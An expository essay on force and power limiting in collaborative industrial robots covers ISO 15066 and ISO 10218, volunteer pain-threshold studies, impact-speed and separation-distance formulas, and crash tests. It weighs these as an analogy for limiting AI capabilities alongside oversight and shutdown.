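# Physical force limits as an analogy for limiting AI capability

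## What does it mean to limit a robot's force instead of relying on stopping it?

Industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, lift and assemble. For most of their history, factories kept them behind fences because the arms are heavy and fast, and nobody can promise that they will always move as intended. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also built lighter arms for use at the same workbench as people, where the arm is likely to bump someone eventually. Many of these rely on a *force limit*, a maximum force, pressure or energy that the robot may transfer to a person on contact. The arm may still hit someone by mistake, but the limit is meant to prevent injury.

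The same idea is appealing for artificial intelligence. If people cannot be sure of catching an AI system's mistakes in time, perhaps designers should restrict what the system can do. Whether that would work for software depends on what limiting force achieves in robot arms, so the engineering comes first.

### Removing a hazard before guarding it

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out a fixed order in which machine designers apply protective measures. The designer starts with *inherently safe design*, which means removing or reducing a hazard by changing the machine itself, "without the use of guards or protective devices". For hazards that the designer cannot reasonably deal with in that way, the next step is safeguarding, which includes fences, interlocked doors and light curtains that halt the machine when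 someone breaks the beam. Information for use comes last and covers warning signs, signals and the manual. The standard also lists training, supervision and protective clothing, but as the responsibility of the machine's user rather than its designer.

Fitting a weaker motor is an example of the first step, while putting a cage around a strong motor is an example of the second. Limiting force seems to belong to the first step. IDEC's *How to Reduce Risks*, a guide from a maker of safety switches, gives limits on forces and speeds as an example of that step.

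ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), the version that the 2010 standard consolidated, bases the order on experience: measures built into the machine tend to stay effective, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and people may ignore instructions. For example, a cage doesn't protect anyone if a technician has propped its door open.

Engineers in many other fields have the same preference. The philosopher Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, describes it as excluding a hazard instead of enclosing it. A chemical engineer does better to run a reaction at low temperature and pressure than to run it hot in a vessel strong enough to hold it. Two years later Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into four groups:

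- Inherently safe design.
- Safety reserves, such as building a bridge to hold twice the heaviest load it will meet.
- Safe fail, which means that a system stays safe when it breaks down. A fuse does this, and so does the handle that stops a train when the driver falls asleep.
- Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

Möller and Hansson argue that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes these methods easier to understand. An engineer dealing with risk knows the probabilities, while one dealing with uncertainty doesn't, and may not even know the possible outcomes. The failure rate of a familiar valve is mostly a matter of risk, while unforeseen failures in complex new software are a matter of uncertainty. Excluding a hazard helps with both. An airship without hydrogen is safe from every way of igniting hydrogen, including ways nobody has thought of, while a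 device for preventing sparks works only against the causes its designer had in mind.

But Hansson also concludes that improving an early barrier doesn't justify cutting the later ones. The builders of the *Titanic* trusted its watertight compartments so much that they gave it lifeboats for only about half the people on board. A robot with a force limit still has an emergency stop button as a later barrier.

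### Four ways to share a space with a robot

ISO's technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), lists four ways a person and a robot may share a workspace.

In a *safety-rated monitored stop*, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space, and the safety system checks that it stays still. In *hand guiding*, a worker leads the arm by hand, often while holding a three-position switch. *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots* (Shida, 2026) explains that the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position and stops if the worker lets go or clenches in a panic. In *speed and separation monitoring*, a laser scanner or similar sensor detects how close the person is, and the robot slows down and then stops before the two can touch. In the fourth mode, *power and force limiting* (PFL), the robot keeps moving near the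 person and may touch them, but its force and pressure must stay below set limits for each region of the body.

The first three modes all depend on stopping. With a monitored stop, the robot has to be at rest before the person arrives. With separation monitoring, the robot has to complete a *protective stop* (one triggered automatically by its safety system, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers) within the remaining distance. Hand guiding involves touching the machine, but if the arm lurches, the worker relies on the switch to stop it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) notes that PFL is the only one of the four modes that accounts for physical contact. This is why a PFL robot can work without a fence or a light curtain.

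ISO's *Robotics* (2025) has since absorbed most of the 2016 specification. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, the new standards no longer count the monitored stop as a collaborative capability, which leaves three modes. The older list of four is still clearer here because it shows how much of robot safety used to consist of halting the machine in time.

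### What the limit guarantees

An ordinary robot accident might begin with a programming error that sends the arm left, toward a worker, when it should go right. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, lists such unexpected movements as a cause of contact injuries, along with component malfunctions and unexpected program changes.

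If safety depends on stopping, several things now have to go right in a row. A sensor has to detect the worker, the safety system has to work out that the gap is too small, and the brakes have to act before the gap closes (how much room that takes is a matter of arithmetic, for the next section). With a force limit, nobody has to notice anything. The designer's claim has the form

$$F(m) \le F_{\max} \quad \text{for every motion } m \text{ the machine can make,}$$

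where $F(m)$ is the force that motion $m$ would exert on a person in its way and $F_{\max}$ is the most that the body part in question should have to take. The important word is "every". The claim covers the motion that the program intends, the motion that the bug produces, and whatever a badly trained neural network might come up with if one were steering the arm. Nobody needs a list of possible errors, which is just as well, since under uncertainty nobody has one.

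How close a real robot comes to that ideal depends on whether the limit is in its physical design or its control system. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, separates passive measures, such as padding, rounded shapes and elastic grippers, from active ones, such as torque sensors and speed limits in the control system. Most power and force limiting (PFL) robots need active measures because their motors are strong enough to exceed the limit. DGUV makes an exception only for miniature robots of inherently safe design. An active limit is a setting that someone with the right access can change. DGUV also asks for speed monitoring alongside force monitoring, so that the robot has time for a "stop reaction" once the force rises.

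So a typical PFL robot still relies on stopping, but it stops after contact has begun, at a speed low enough for that to be acceptable. It also still relies on software, but the part that has to be trusted is a small safety-rated component that caps the arm's motions, rather than the large and often rewritten program that plans them. This is a real gain, since engineers can test a small fixed component far more thoroughly than a learned policy, but it is a weaker guarantee than "safe whatever the software does".

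In 2025 ISO created a category for robots with this stronger kind of limit, called Class I. Ferraro and colleagues set out its three conditions. The moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, the tip of the arm cannot travel faster than 250 mm per second, and the arm cannot exert more than 50 newtons. These figures describe the most the arm can do without any safety function. Fifty newtons is below the onset of pain for every body area in the study that ISO drew on. Because the arm is so limited, ISO accepts less dependable safety controls. Class I robots need only performance level b, on a scale from a to e, while other robots usually need level d. A manufacturer can reach level b with a single channel of electronics and nothing to monitor it.

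Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO robotics committee, says in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Class I is meant for "very weak robots" and that he expects the vast majority of robots to fall into the other class.

A force limit also doesn't protect against hazards other than force. ISO's drafters note that the same kind of handling task can involve a hot metal bolt or a box of tissues. For that reason, they dropped the term "collaborative robot" in 2025 and now call only a whole application (arm, tool, workpiece and task together) collaborative. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe collaborative robots are safe by design may skip other precautions.

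### Carrying the idea over to AI

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, brought the four groups of safety principles into machine learning a decade ago. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, and then looks for a counterpart to each group. Safety reserves become a way of choosing a model. If $\theta$ stands for what the designer does not know about the conditions of use, $R(h,\theta)$ for the expected loss of model $h$, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest loss anyone could have reached by knowing $\theta$, the designer keeps the worst-case ratio

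$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

small. Safe fail becomes the "reject option", in which a model that cannot give a reliable prediction declines to give one and hands the case to a person. Procedural safeguards become better user interfaces, along with open code and data that outsiders can audit.

For inherently safe design, Varshney proposes using models that people can interpret and excluding inputs with no causal link to the outcome. These measures are meant to prevent hidden quirks that a model picks up from its training data. Varshney accepts that they may reduce accuracy, but a less capable model is not the aim, so citing this work as a precedent for weaker AI is a stretch. The fuller version of the paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), comes closer to the robot case. It observes that handing over to a human suits only systems with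 long enough time scales, and that at the scale of milliseconds only something like a dead man's switch will work.

The forum post *Safe AIs through engineering principles* explicitly proposes building AI systems "so limited that they are inherently safe". It compares them to nuclear reactors, which engineers design so that even a meltdown cannot bring together enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion. The post's picture of AI as a short loop that picks the best-scoring option from a list is outdated, but the first objection in the replies is still relevant. The commenter grants that a limited AI would be safer but argues that it would be proportionately less useful, and that one reason people might want a powerful AI is to stop somebody else from releasing a dangerous one.

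"Limit" can mean several things, which easily causes confusion, so the terms need definitions. *Capability* is what an AI system can do if it, or its user, tries. A *capability limit* is meant to bound this regardless of what the system or its user wants. For example, a model has a capability limit if it cannot devise a working cyberattack under any instructions. An *access limit* leaves capability unchanged but restricts what the system is permitted or connected to do, including which tools and networks it can reach, how much money it can spend, and how many copies of it run. *Oversight* means watching what the system does and intervening when it does wrong. *Shutdown*, the last resort of oversight, means halting the system.

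The Class I arm corresponds to a capability limit, because the arm itself is weak. A fence corresponds to an access limit, because it leaves the arm's strength unchanged. The scanner corresponds to oversight, and the protective stop to shutdown. A strong arm with a software force cap doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the arm is still capable of more force than the setting allows.

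With those terms, the argument from robots to AI runs as follows:

1. Force limits made it safe for people to work beside robots without having to trust the robots' controllers.
2. In an advanced AI system the controller is the trained model, and nobody can yet trust it enough to rely on its good behavior, or be certain that overseers would halt it in time.
3. A capability limit would bound the harm from an AI system's errors in the way that a force limit bounds the harm from a collision.
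4. Therefore developers should limit what AI systems can do, and not only oversee them and shut them down.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about injuries, and it needs the qualification that we still have to trust the part that enforces the cap. The analogy depends on premise 3, which people who find the comparison attractive tend to leave unstated. Premise 3 may fail because force is measured in newtons and the human body determines how much is too much, while cognitive capability may have no agreed unit and no known ceiling. Even if premise 3 holds, the conclusion has other problems. A robot that packs boxes is no more useful for being able to break a wrist, but the capability that makes an AI system dangerous may also make it more useful. A developer that accepts a limit may also have competitors that do not.

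## How is a safe force calculated, and how does it compare with stopping in time?

To set a force limit, researchers first measure how hard a machine can press on a person's chest or finger before it hurts. An engineer then converts that force into a limit the robot's controller can enforce, usually a maximum speed. The calculation fits on half a page, but its inputs are less certain than they appear in the official table of limits. We can use the same physics to calculate how quickly a robot that stops on contact has to react.

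### Asking volunteers when it hurts

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* names two levels at which the drafters could set a limit: the pain threshold, where pressure starts to feel painful, and the onset of injury, meaning a swelling or a small bruise. The first limits came from searches of the injury literature, which has plenty on car crashes but little on bumps, so DGUV paid for experiments.

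DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults, aged 18 to 66, at 29 points on the body. Vacuum cushions held each volunteer still while a machine pressed a rounded square plunger, 14 mm on a side, against the skin. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple), and the volunteer pushed a button when it began to hurt.

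According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the median pain threshold was 15 N at the chewing muscle and 58 N at the pad of the index finger. At the finger, thresholds ranged from 35 N at the 10th percentile to 102 N at the 90th. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than others, while age made little difference. The tests caused 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, which suggests that pain starts well before injury, at least in healthy people. The researchers did not think the results would readily apply to sick people.

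ISO used the pressures from this study in its 2016 specification. Each limit is the third quartile of the volunteers' thresholds, the value that three quarters of them fell below. This choice is defensible, but it means that most people would already feel slight pain at the limit.

DGUV explains in its notes that the force limits in the same table come instead from a review of 180 literature sources and are meant to prevent minor injuries rather than pain. The limit for the chest is 140 N.

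That figure applies to *quasi-static* contact, which ISO defines as contact where the robot can clamp a body part against something else. In *transient* contact, the body part is free to recoil. Flesh tolerates more force for a moment than for several seconds, so the table's limits for transient contact are twice as high, or 280 N for the chest. The factor of two also came from the literature. DGUV lists no such multiplier for the skull and face, and asks designers to lay out the workplace so that the arm cannot reach the head.

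Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, replaced much of this guesswork with measurements. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report that the team tested clamping on volunteers with a plunger and impacts with a pendulum. The team released the pendulum from increasing heights until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they couldn't tense up before the blow. The physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscles because nerves that control vital functions run close by.

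From these tests on 112 people, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, proposed new limits. Here are some of them beside the 2016 ones, in newtons, for contact with a blunt surface:

| Body part | 2016, clamped | 2016, brief | Proposed 2022, clamped | Proposed 2022, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 | 280 | 80 | 110 |
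| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 60 | 90 |
| Thigh | 220 | 440 | 140 | 200 |
| Shin | 130 | 260 | 150 | 260 |
| Forefinger pad | 140 | 280 | 150 | 390 |

The doubling for brief contact is fairly accurate on average. The measured ratio for blunt contact was 1.8, though it ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body part. The limits for the trunk seem less accurate, since the new figure for a blow to the breastbone is only 40% of the old one.

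Part of that gap arises because the new limits are meant to prevent pain, while the old force limits are meant to prevent injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. Three times 110 N is 330 N, so by that rough factor the old limit of 280 N would still prevent bruises but not pain. Another volunteer study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, fits this reading. Its subjects began to feel pain below the ISO limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them, and very few bruised.

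The disagreement over pressure is harder to explain. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz test on a control group of 11 people, using the same type of machine. Pain began at similar forces but at much lower pressures: 70 N/cm² at the breastbone instead of 120, and 70 at the palm of the dominant hand instead of 260. Since the forces roughly agreed, the most likely cause is how one of the teams measured or processed the pressure. Behrens and Pliske write that they don't believe the Mainz figures are people's actual pain thresholds, and recommend replacing them. ISO said in 2016 that it expected its values to change.

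### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can't set the force of a collision directly, but it can set the speed. To connect the two, ISO treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the flesh. The model has five quantities:

- $m_R$ is the effective mass of the robot, meaning the mass that a person would feel at the point of contact.
- $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part, including whatever else moves with it.
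- $k$ is the stiffness of the flesh, in newtons per meter of compression.
- $v$ is the speed at which the two meet.
- $F_{\max}$ is the force limit for that body part.

Zanella and colleagues derive the result step by step. When the robot hits, it slows down and the body part speeds up, until for an instant both move at the same speed. The flesh is then at its most compressed and the force at its peak. Because momentum is conserved, the common speed is $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$. The two masses have less kinetic energy at that moment than the robot had before the collision, and the difference is

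$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the *reduced mass* of the pair. The missing energy has gone into the flesh, and a spring under a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal and solving for the speed gives

$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v_{\max}^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

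Zanella and colleagues point out that this result is the same whether the arm then bounces off or stays in contact, because the peak has already passed.

ISO estimates the robot's effective mass with a rule of thumb, $m_R = M/2 + m_L$, where $M$ is the mass of all the moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload (the tool and whatever it carries). Only half of $M$ counts because the parts of the arm near the base hardly move.

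Suppose that an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg payload bumps into someone's chest. The robot's effective mass is 10 + 5 = 15 kg. DGUV gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. For the body's effective mass, take 40 kg, the figure that Schneider, Seizmeir and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Additional Padding*, use for the shoulder. The reduced mass is then (40 × 15)/(40 + 15) = 10.9 kg, and with the brief-contact limit of 280 N,

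$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{10.9 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.54 \text{ m/s}.$$

This is about a third of walking speed. At the limit, the chest compresses by 11 mm and absorbs 1.6 joules, about as much energy as a one-kilogram bag of sugar gains by falling 16 cm.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 m/s |
| Robot's effective mass doubles to 30 kg | 0.43 m/s |
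| A wall behind the person prevents recoil | 0.46 m/s |
| The same wall, with the clamping limit of 140 N | 0.23 m/s |
| Limit of 110 N from the later volunteer tests | 0.21 m/s |

Doubling the robot's effective mass lowers the safe speed by only a fifth, because the person's 40 kg can still move out of the way. Even an enormously heavy machine could touch the chest at 0.28 m/s without exceeding 280 N, although it would then carry on and push the person over. The force limit matters more because the safe speed is proportional to it. Choosing the 2022 figure over the 2016 one slows the robot by 60%. The largest uncertainty in the calculation is therefore how much force a person can tolerate.

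### How far to trust the formula

Schneider and colleagues tested the formula on a real robot. They hung a 40 kg weight from a crane rail to represent a shoulder, attached a force gauge, and hit it with a Yaskawa arm carrying a 6 kg steel shaft. The formula allows 0.52 m/s for this setup. When the arm struck with the rounded cap of its smaller elbow, the force stayed within the limit up to about 0.9 m/s, so the formula's speed limit was lower than necessary.

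With the hard edge of the larger elbow cap, however, the arm exceeded the pressure limit at 0.07 m/s, and the fastest compliant speed was 0.06 m/s. The formula had allowed a speed nearly nine times too high. A version of the formula that uses pressure instead of force still allowed 0.42 m/s. Covering the edge with five millimeters of neoprene raised the fastest compliant speed to 0.72 m/s. These figures are rough because the rig swung during collisions and the pressure films were imprecise, but no plausible measurement error explains such a large gap between the formula and the measurements.

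Pressure is force divided by area, so an edge raises the pressure by concentrating the force on a small area. The same arm may be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver. DGUV therefore has engineers measure force and pressure on the finished installation, and again after a change of program or parts. During the measurement, they may count only the speed and force limits that belong to the robot's safety system. If another part of the software also keeps the arm slow, they have to switch that limit off or assume the worst case.

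The rule of thumb for the robot's mass is another weak point. The mass that a person feels depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues give a more exact expression, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$m_R = \left(u^{\top} J B^{-1} J^{\top} u\right)^{-1}$$

where $u$ is the direction of the contact, $B$ is a matrix of the arm's inertias in its current pose, and $J$ is the matrix that converts the speeds of the joints into the velocity of the point that hits. The rule of thumb is usually too high, which only makes the robot slower than necessary. In some poses it is too low, and then the formula allows too much speed.

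The guarantee also covers only what the robot contributes to a collision, a gap that no robot designer can close. The $v$ in the formula is the speed at which the two bodies meet, so a person who walks at 1.6 m/s into an arm moving toward them at 0.54 m/s meets it at about four times the permitted speed. StandICT.eu's *RIA TR R15.806-2018* describes an American test method that excludes forces from human motion. This is reasonable, because people can also hurt themselves by walking into a robot that is switched off.

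### The distance needed to stop

If contact isn't allowed at all, the designer has to calculate a distance instead. ISO calls this the *protective separation distance*, the shortest gap permitted between a person and any dangerous moving part. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) writes it as

$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed $v_h$, during the robot's reaction time $T_r$ and its stopping time $T_s$. The second is how far the robot travels at speed $v_r$ before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. If nothing measures the person's speed, the designer has to assume 1.6 m/s.

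Take the arm from the chest example, moving at 0.54 m/s, and suppose that it needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a halt. Then

$$S_p = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 0.54 \times 0.1 + \frac{0.54 \times 0.3}{2} \approx 0.78 \text{ m}$$

before the allowances. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) arrives at a similar figure, about 0.8 m, for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. So a robot that is slow enough to bump into someone acceptably would have to keep more than three quarters of a meter away if bumping were forbidden. The person's own walking accounts for 64 of the 78 centimeters.

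With the same brakes, an arm moving twice as fast takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far while braking, so the total gap needed rises to 1.55 m. For the slower arm, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 21 cm. If the engineers measured a reaction time of 0.1 seconds in the lab but the system sometimes takes 0.3 seconds, the gap will then be 43 cm too short, and the robot may hit the person before it has stopped.

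Designers therefore have to work with the worst case. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, this includes the software's longest processing time, the sensors' update rate, and how the hardware behaves when it develops a fault. Estimates can easily be too optimistic. In an example from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, an arm moving at 5 m/s reacts in 4 milliseconds, takes 0.1 seconds to stop, and needs a separation of only 0.236 m, excluding sensor allowances. That figure assumes the arm brakes within 50 mm. If the arm slowed evenly over 0.1 seconds, it would travel 250 mm while braking, and the separation would have to be about 0.44 m.

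Turned around, the formula gives the speed that the robot may have at a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does this for a robot with constant deceleration $a$, with $S$ as the current distance and $C$ now covering all the uncertainty in sensing:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 - 2a(C-S)} - aT_r - v_h.$$

This speed falls to zero at $S = v_hT_r + C$. In the example, the robot must stand still whenever a person is within 16 cm plus the allowance. Under a force limit, it could keep moving at 0.54 m/s.

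Stopping in time and limiting force require different knowledge. To stop in time, the robot needs a working sensor that covers every approach, and its designers need to know the longest delays in the system. They need to know little about how sharp the tool is or which part of the body is in the way, because the robot is supposed to stop before it touches anyone. Limiting force doesn't require detecting the person's approach, but the designers have to know the tool, the payload, the body part that could be hit and how much force it can tolerate. They can't rely on a limit calculated for a gripper if someone replaces the gripper with a blade.

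In its 2025 revision, ISO seems to place more confidence in the stopping calculation. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the separation formulas are now in a normative annex, which users of the standard must follow, while the procedure for measuring force and pressure is in an informative one.

Designers can also combine the methods. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, compare the speeds that each allows for a robot with an effective mass of 14 kg near someone's upper arm. Beyond about 130 mm, stopping in time allows more speed, and closer than that, limiting force does. (Their version of the stopping rule leaves out the person's walking. With walking included, the chest example has its crossover at 78 cm.) They then propose a joint rule for a person who can't recoil,

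$$v \le \frac{d}{T_s} + \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}},$$

where $d$ is the distance between robot and person. Under this rule, the robot may move fast at a distance as long as it can slow to a safe impact speed by the time of contact. It never has to stop completely. But the extra speed depends on the sensor, and if the sensor fails, the robot arrives too fast.

### Limits by design and limits by control

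A force limit can lie in the arm's design or in its control system, and ABB's two-armed YuMi comes close to being limited by design. When Lucci and colleagues set out to test their rule on a YuMi, the robot already met ISO's limits at full speed, so they had to cut the limits to a tenth of their real values before the rule had any effect.

Stronger arms often rely on a protective stop after contact. Sensors measure the torque in the joints, and when it is higher than the planned motion requires, the safety system treats the excess as a collision and stops the arm.

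How much of the protection comes from the stop depends on the kind of contact. In the spring model, the force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation, at

$$t = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{k}},$$

which for the chest example is 33 milliseconds. A robot that takes 100 milliseconds to react does nothing about that peak. What protects the person from the first blow is the arm's low speed and low mass at the moment of contact, and those were in place before anything went wrong.

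Clamping is different because a strong arm with torque sensors has to detect something and stop in time, just like a robot behind a laser scanner. Suppose the arm pins someone against a wall at 0.23 m/s, the speed in the table above. The force reaches 140 N after the chest has given way by less than 6 mm, which takes about 24 milliseconds. If the motors are strong enough to keep the arm moving for the full 100 milliseconds, it presses in by 23 mm, and the force under the spring model is around 570 N, four times the limit. Real flesh isn't a perfect spring, so this is only a rough estimate. To stay within 140 N with that delay, the arm would have to move at under 6 cm per second. With a reaction time of 10 milliseconds, the delay would hardly matter.

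A torque sensor only has to detect a push on the robot arm, which is easier than detecting a person anywhere in the surrounding space, as a scanner must. But torque sensing can still produce false alarms. When Schneider and colleagues tried a sensitive setting of 50 N, they couldn't complete some of their forearm tests because the robot arm's own acceleration triggered the protective stop. A factory that has such false alarms has a reason to choose a less sensitive setting.

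The contrast between limiting and stopping is therefore less sharp than the phrase "force-limited robot" implies. If the stop fails on an arm with weak motors, the person is still safe. If it fails on a strong arm that moves slowly, the speed cap softens the first blow, but nothing prevents the crushing that may follow. If a robot that relies on its scanner fails to stop, it can hit the person at full working speed. These cases differ in how much harm the machine can do between the start of a fault and the moment the stop takes effect. A limit built into the arm caps that harm however long the delay lasts, while a limit that works by sensing and stopping caps it only if the delay is short enough. The same distinction applies to an AI system whose developers call it limited because a filter cuts off dangerous outputs, since the model behind the filter can still produce them.

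## Has limiting force made people safer, and under what conditions?

The argument from robots to AI starts from the claim that force limits made it safe to work beside robots. Evidence on this claim comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers deliberately hit dummies and volunteers with robots, and from accident records. The laboratory evidence is good, but the accident records are too coarse to show whether force-limited robots injure fewer people than other robots do.

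### Crash tests with robots

At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, took a 14 kg arm to the crash-test facility of the German automobile club ADAC. The arm struck a standard car-crash dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s, and ADAC calculated the injury measures that it uses for cars. The best known is the Head Injury Criterion,

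$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1<t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{5/2}$$

where $a(t)$ is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, $g$. The formula picks out the stretch of time, from $t_1$ to $t_2$, in which hard acceleration lasts long enough to do the most damage.

Bicchi and Tonietti, and separately Zinn and colleagues, brought the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) into robotics in 2004, but they entered acceleration in meters per second squared instead of $g$. The HIC raises acceleration to the power of 5/2, so this mistake makes the result about 300 times too high.

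With the right units, the arm looked harmless, as every measure for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the range that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety program, marks green. The main reason is that the arm moved more slowly than cars in crash tests, which usually begin at around 10 m/s. The team then programmed the arm to keep moving after contact and let it hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 m/s on the head. The volunteer was unhurt, but one healthy person is a small sample.

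The researchers also tested three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, against a replica of the dummy's head. Their simulations had predicted that beyond a certain point, extra weight would make little difference, and the HIC hardly differed between the two larger machines. By the car industry's conversion table, the chance of a serious injury at 2 m/s was at most about 0.15%. At 3.7 m/s, the chance for the largest robot was 3.6%, which was still in the green range.

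The spring model from the previous section explains why. Compared with an infinitely heavy robot at the same speed, a robot of effective mass $m_R$ produces a fraction

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}}$$

of the force. For a head of about 4 kg, a robot with an effective mass of 17 kg already reaches 90%, so another two tonnes can add only the last tenth. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by a huge robot to running into a wall at the same speed, which is unpleasant at 2 m/s but seldom deadly.

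Stopping the arm did not soften these blows. The force on the dummy's head rose and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the arm's joints had begun to rise. The team also tried triggering the reaction from an accelerometer at the point of impact, which is about as fast as detection can get, but the injury measures stayed the same because the motors couldn't remove energy from the arm quickly enough.

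Car-industry measures are a crude guide, though. Engineers designed them to separate life-threatening injuries from survivable ones, so a robot can break someone's cheekbone and still get a good score. The DLR team estimated the forces on individual bones and found that a heavy robot could fracture most bones of the face at 0.5 to 1 m/s. Only the forehead could withstand about 2 m/s.

Clamping changes the picture completely. The team simulated each robot hitting a head that rests against something solid, at 2 m/s, with the robot braking as hard as it can from the moment of contact. The forces, in kilonewtons, were:

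| Weight of robot | Upper jaw | Forehead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 54 kg | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 235 kg | 5.1 | 16.3 |
| 2,350 kg | 23.6 | 86.3 |

An upper jaw breaks at about 0.66 kN. Every robot in the table would break it, and all but the lightest would also break the forehead. A robot's weight barely matters when the head can move away, but when the head is against a wall, the heaviest robot presses about 20 times harder than the lightest.

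Even a light robot arm can be dangerous when it straightens. Near full extension, its joints gain so much leverage that the force at the tip theoretically rises toward infinity, however slowly the arm moves. The team calculated that a rigid arm could break a trapped jaw if contact began within about 27 cm of full extension. Collision detection reduced that distance to about 2 cm, because a slow squeeze, unlike a fast blow, leaves the arm time to stop.

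This matters because clamping is common. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* describes clamping and squeezing as the most common injuries from industrial robots, and a United Auto Workers report that the DLR team cites attributes most robot injuries to clamping.

### A weak robot holding a knife

All of those tests used blunt objects. In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) later fixed household blades and a screwdriver to the robot arm. They first drove the tools into a block of silicone at 0.25 m/s, the speed ISO then recommended for robots working near people. When the robot did not react to the contact, the kitchen knife went in 35 mm at a force of 220 N. That is less than the 280 N that ISO's 2016 specification allows for a brief blow to the chest.

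The team then tested the robot on a dead pig's leg and, according to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, on the arm of the study's leader. They found that the robot could cause lethal wounds, and tested a collision-detection method that stops it. At 0.25 m/s, a blade takes at least 140 milliseconds to sink in 35 mm, which leaves time to stop it partway. With a knife, stopping the robot provides much of the protection that low speed provides in a blunt collision.

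Limiting a robot's force doesn't remove the danger of a sharp tool. At a safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, a maker of force-limited arms, asked whether it would be acceptable for a "wimpy" robot to handle a knife beside people. She answered that it would need a guard, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016).

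A Class I robot arm, the weakest category in the 2025 standard, can exert at most 50 N. If it pushes that hard with a knife whose tip has an area of one square millimeter, the pressure is 5,000 N/cm². ISO's limit at the breastbone, based on the pain thresholds of volunteers in Mainz, is 120 N/cm². To stay within that limit, the arm could press with only 1.2 N, and few knives would cut much at that force.

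ISO's pressure limits would therefore rule out the knife even though its force limits would allow it. But the pressure depends on the tool, which the arm's manufacturer usually doesn't choose.

This is why the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, ISO's main robot standard, uses "collaborative" only for a whole application, not for the arm itself. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, add that someone has to verify and validate the application first. The integrator, the company that installs the robot and its tool, therefore has to assess the risks of each new application and can't rely on the arm's label.

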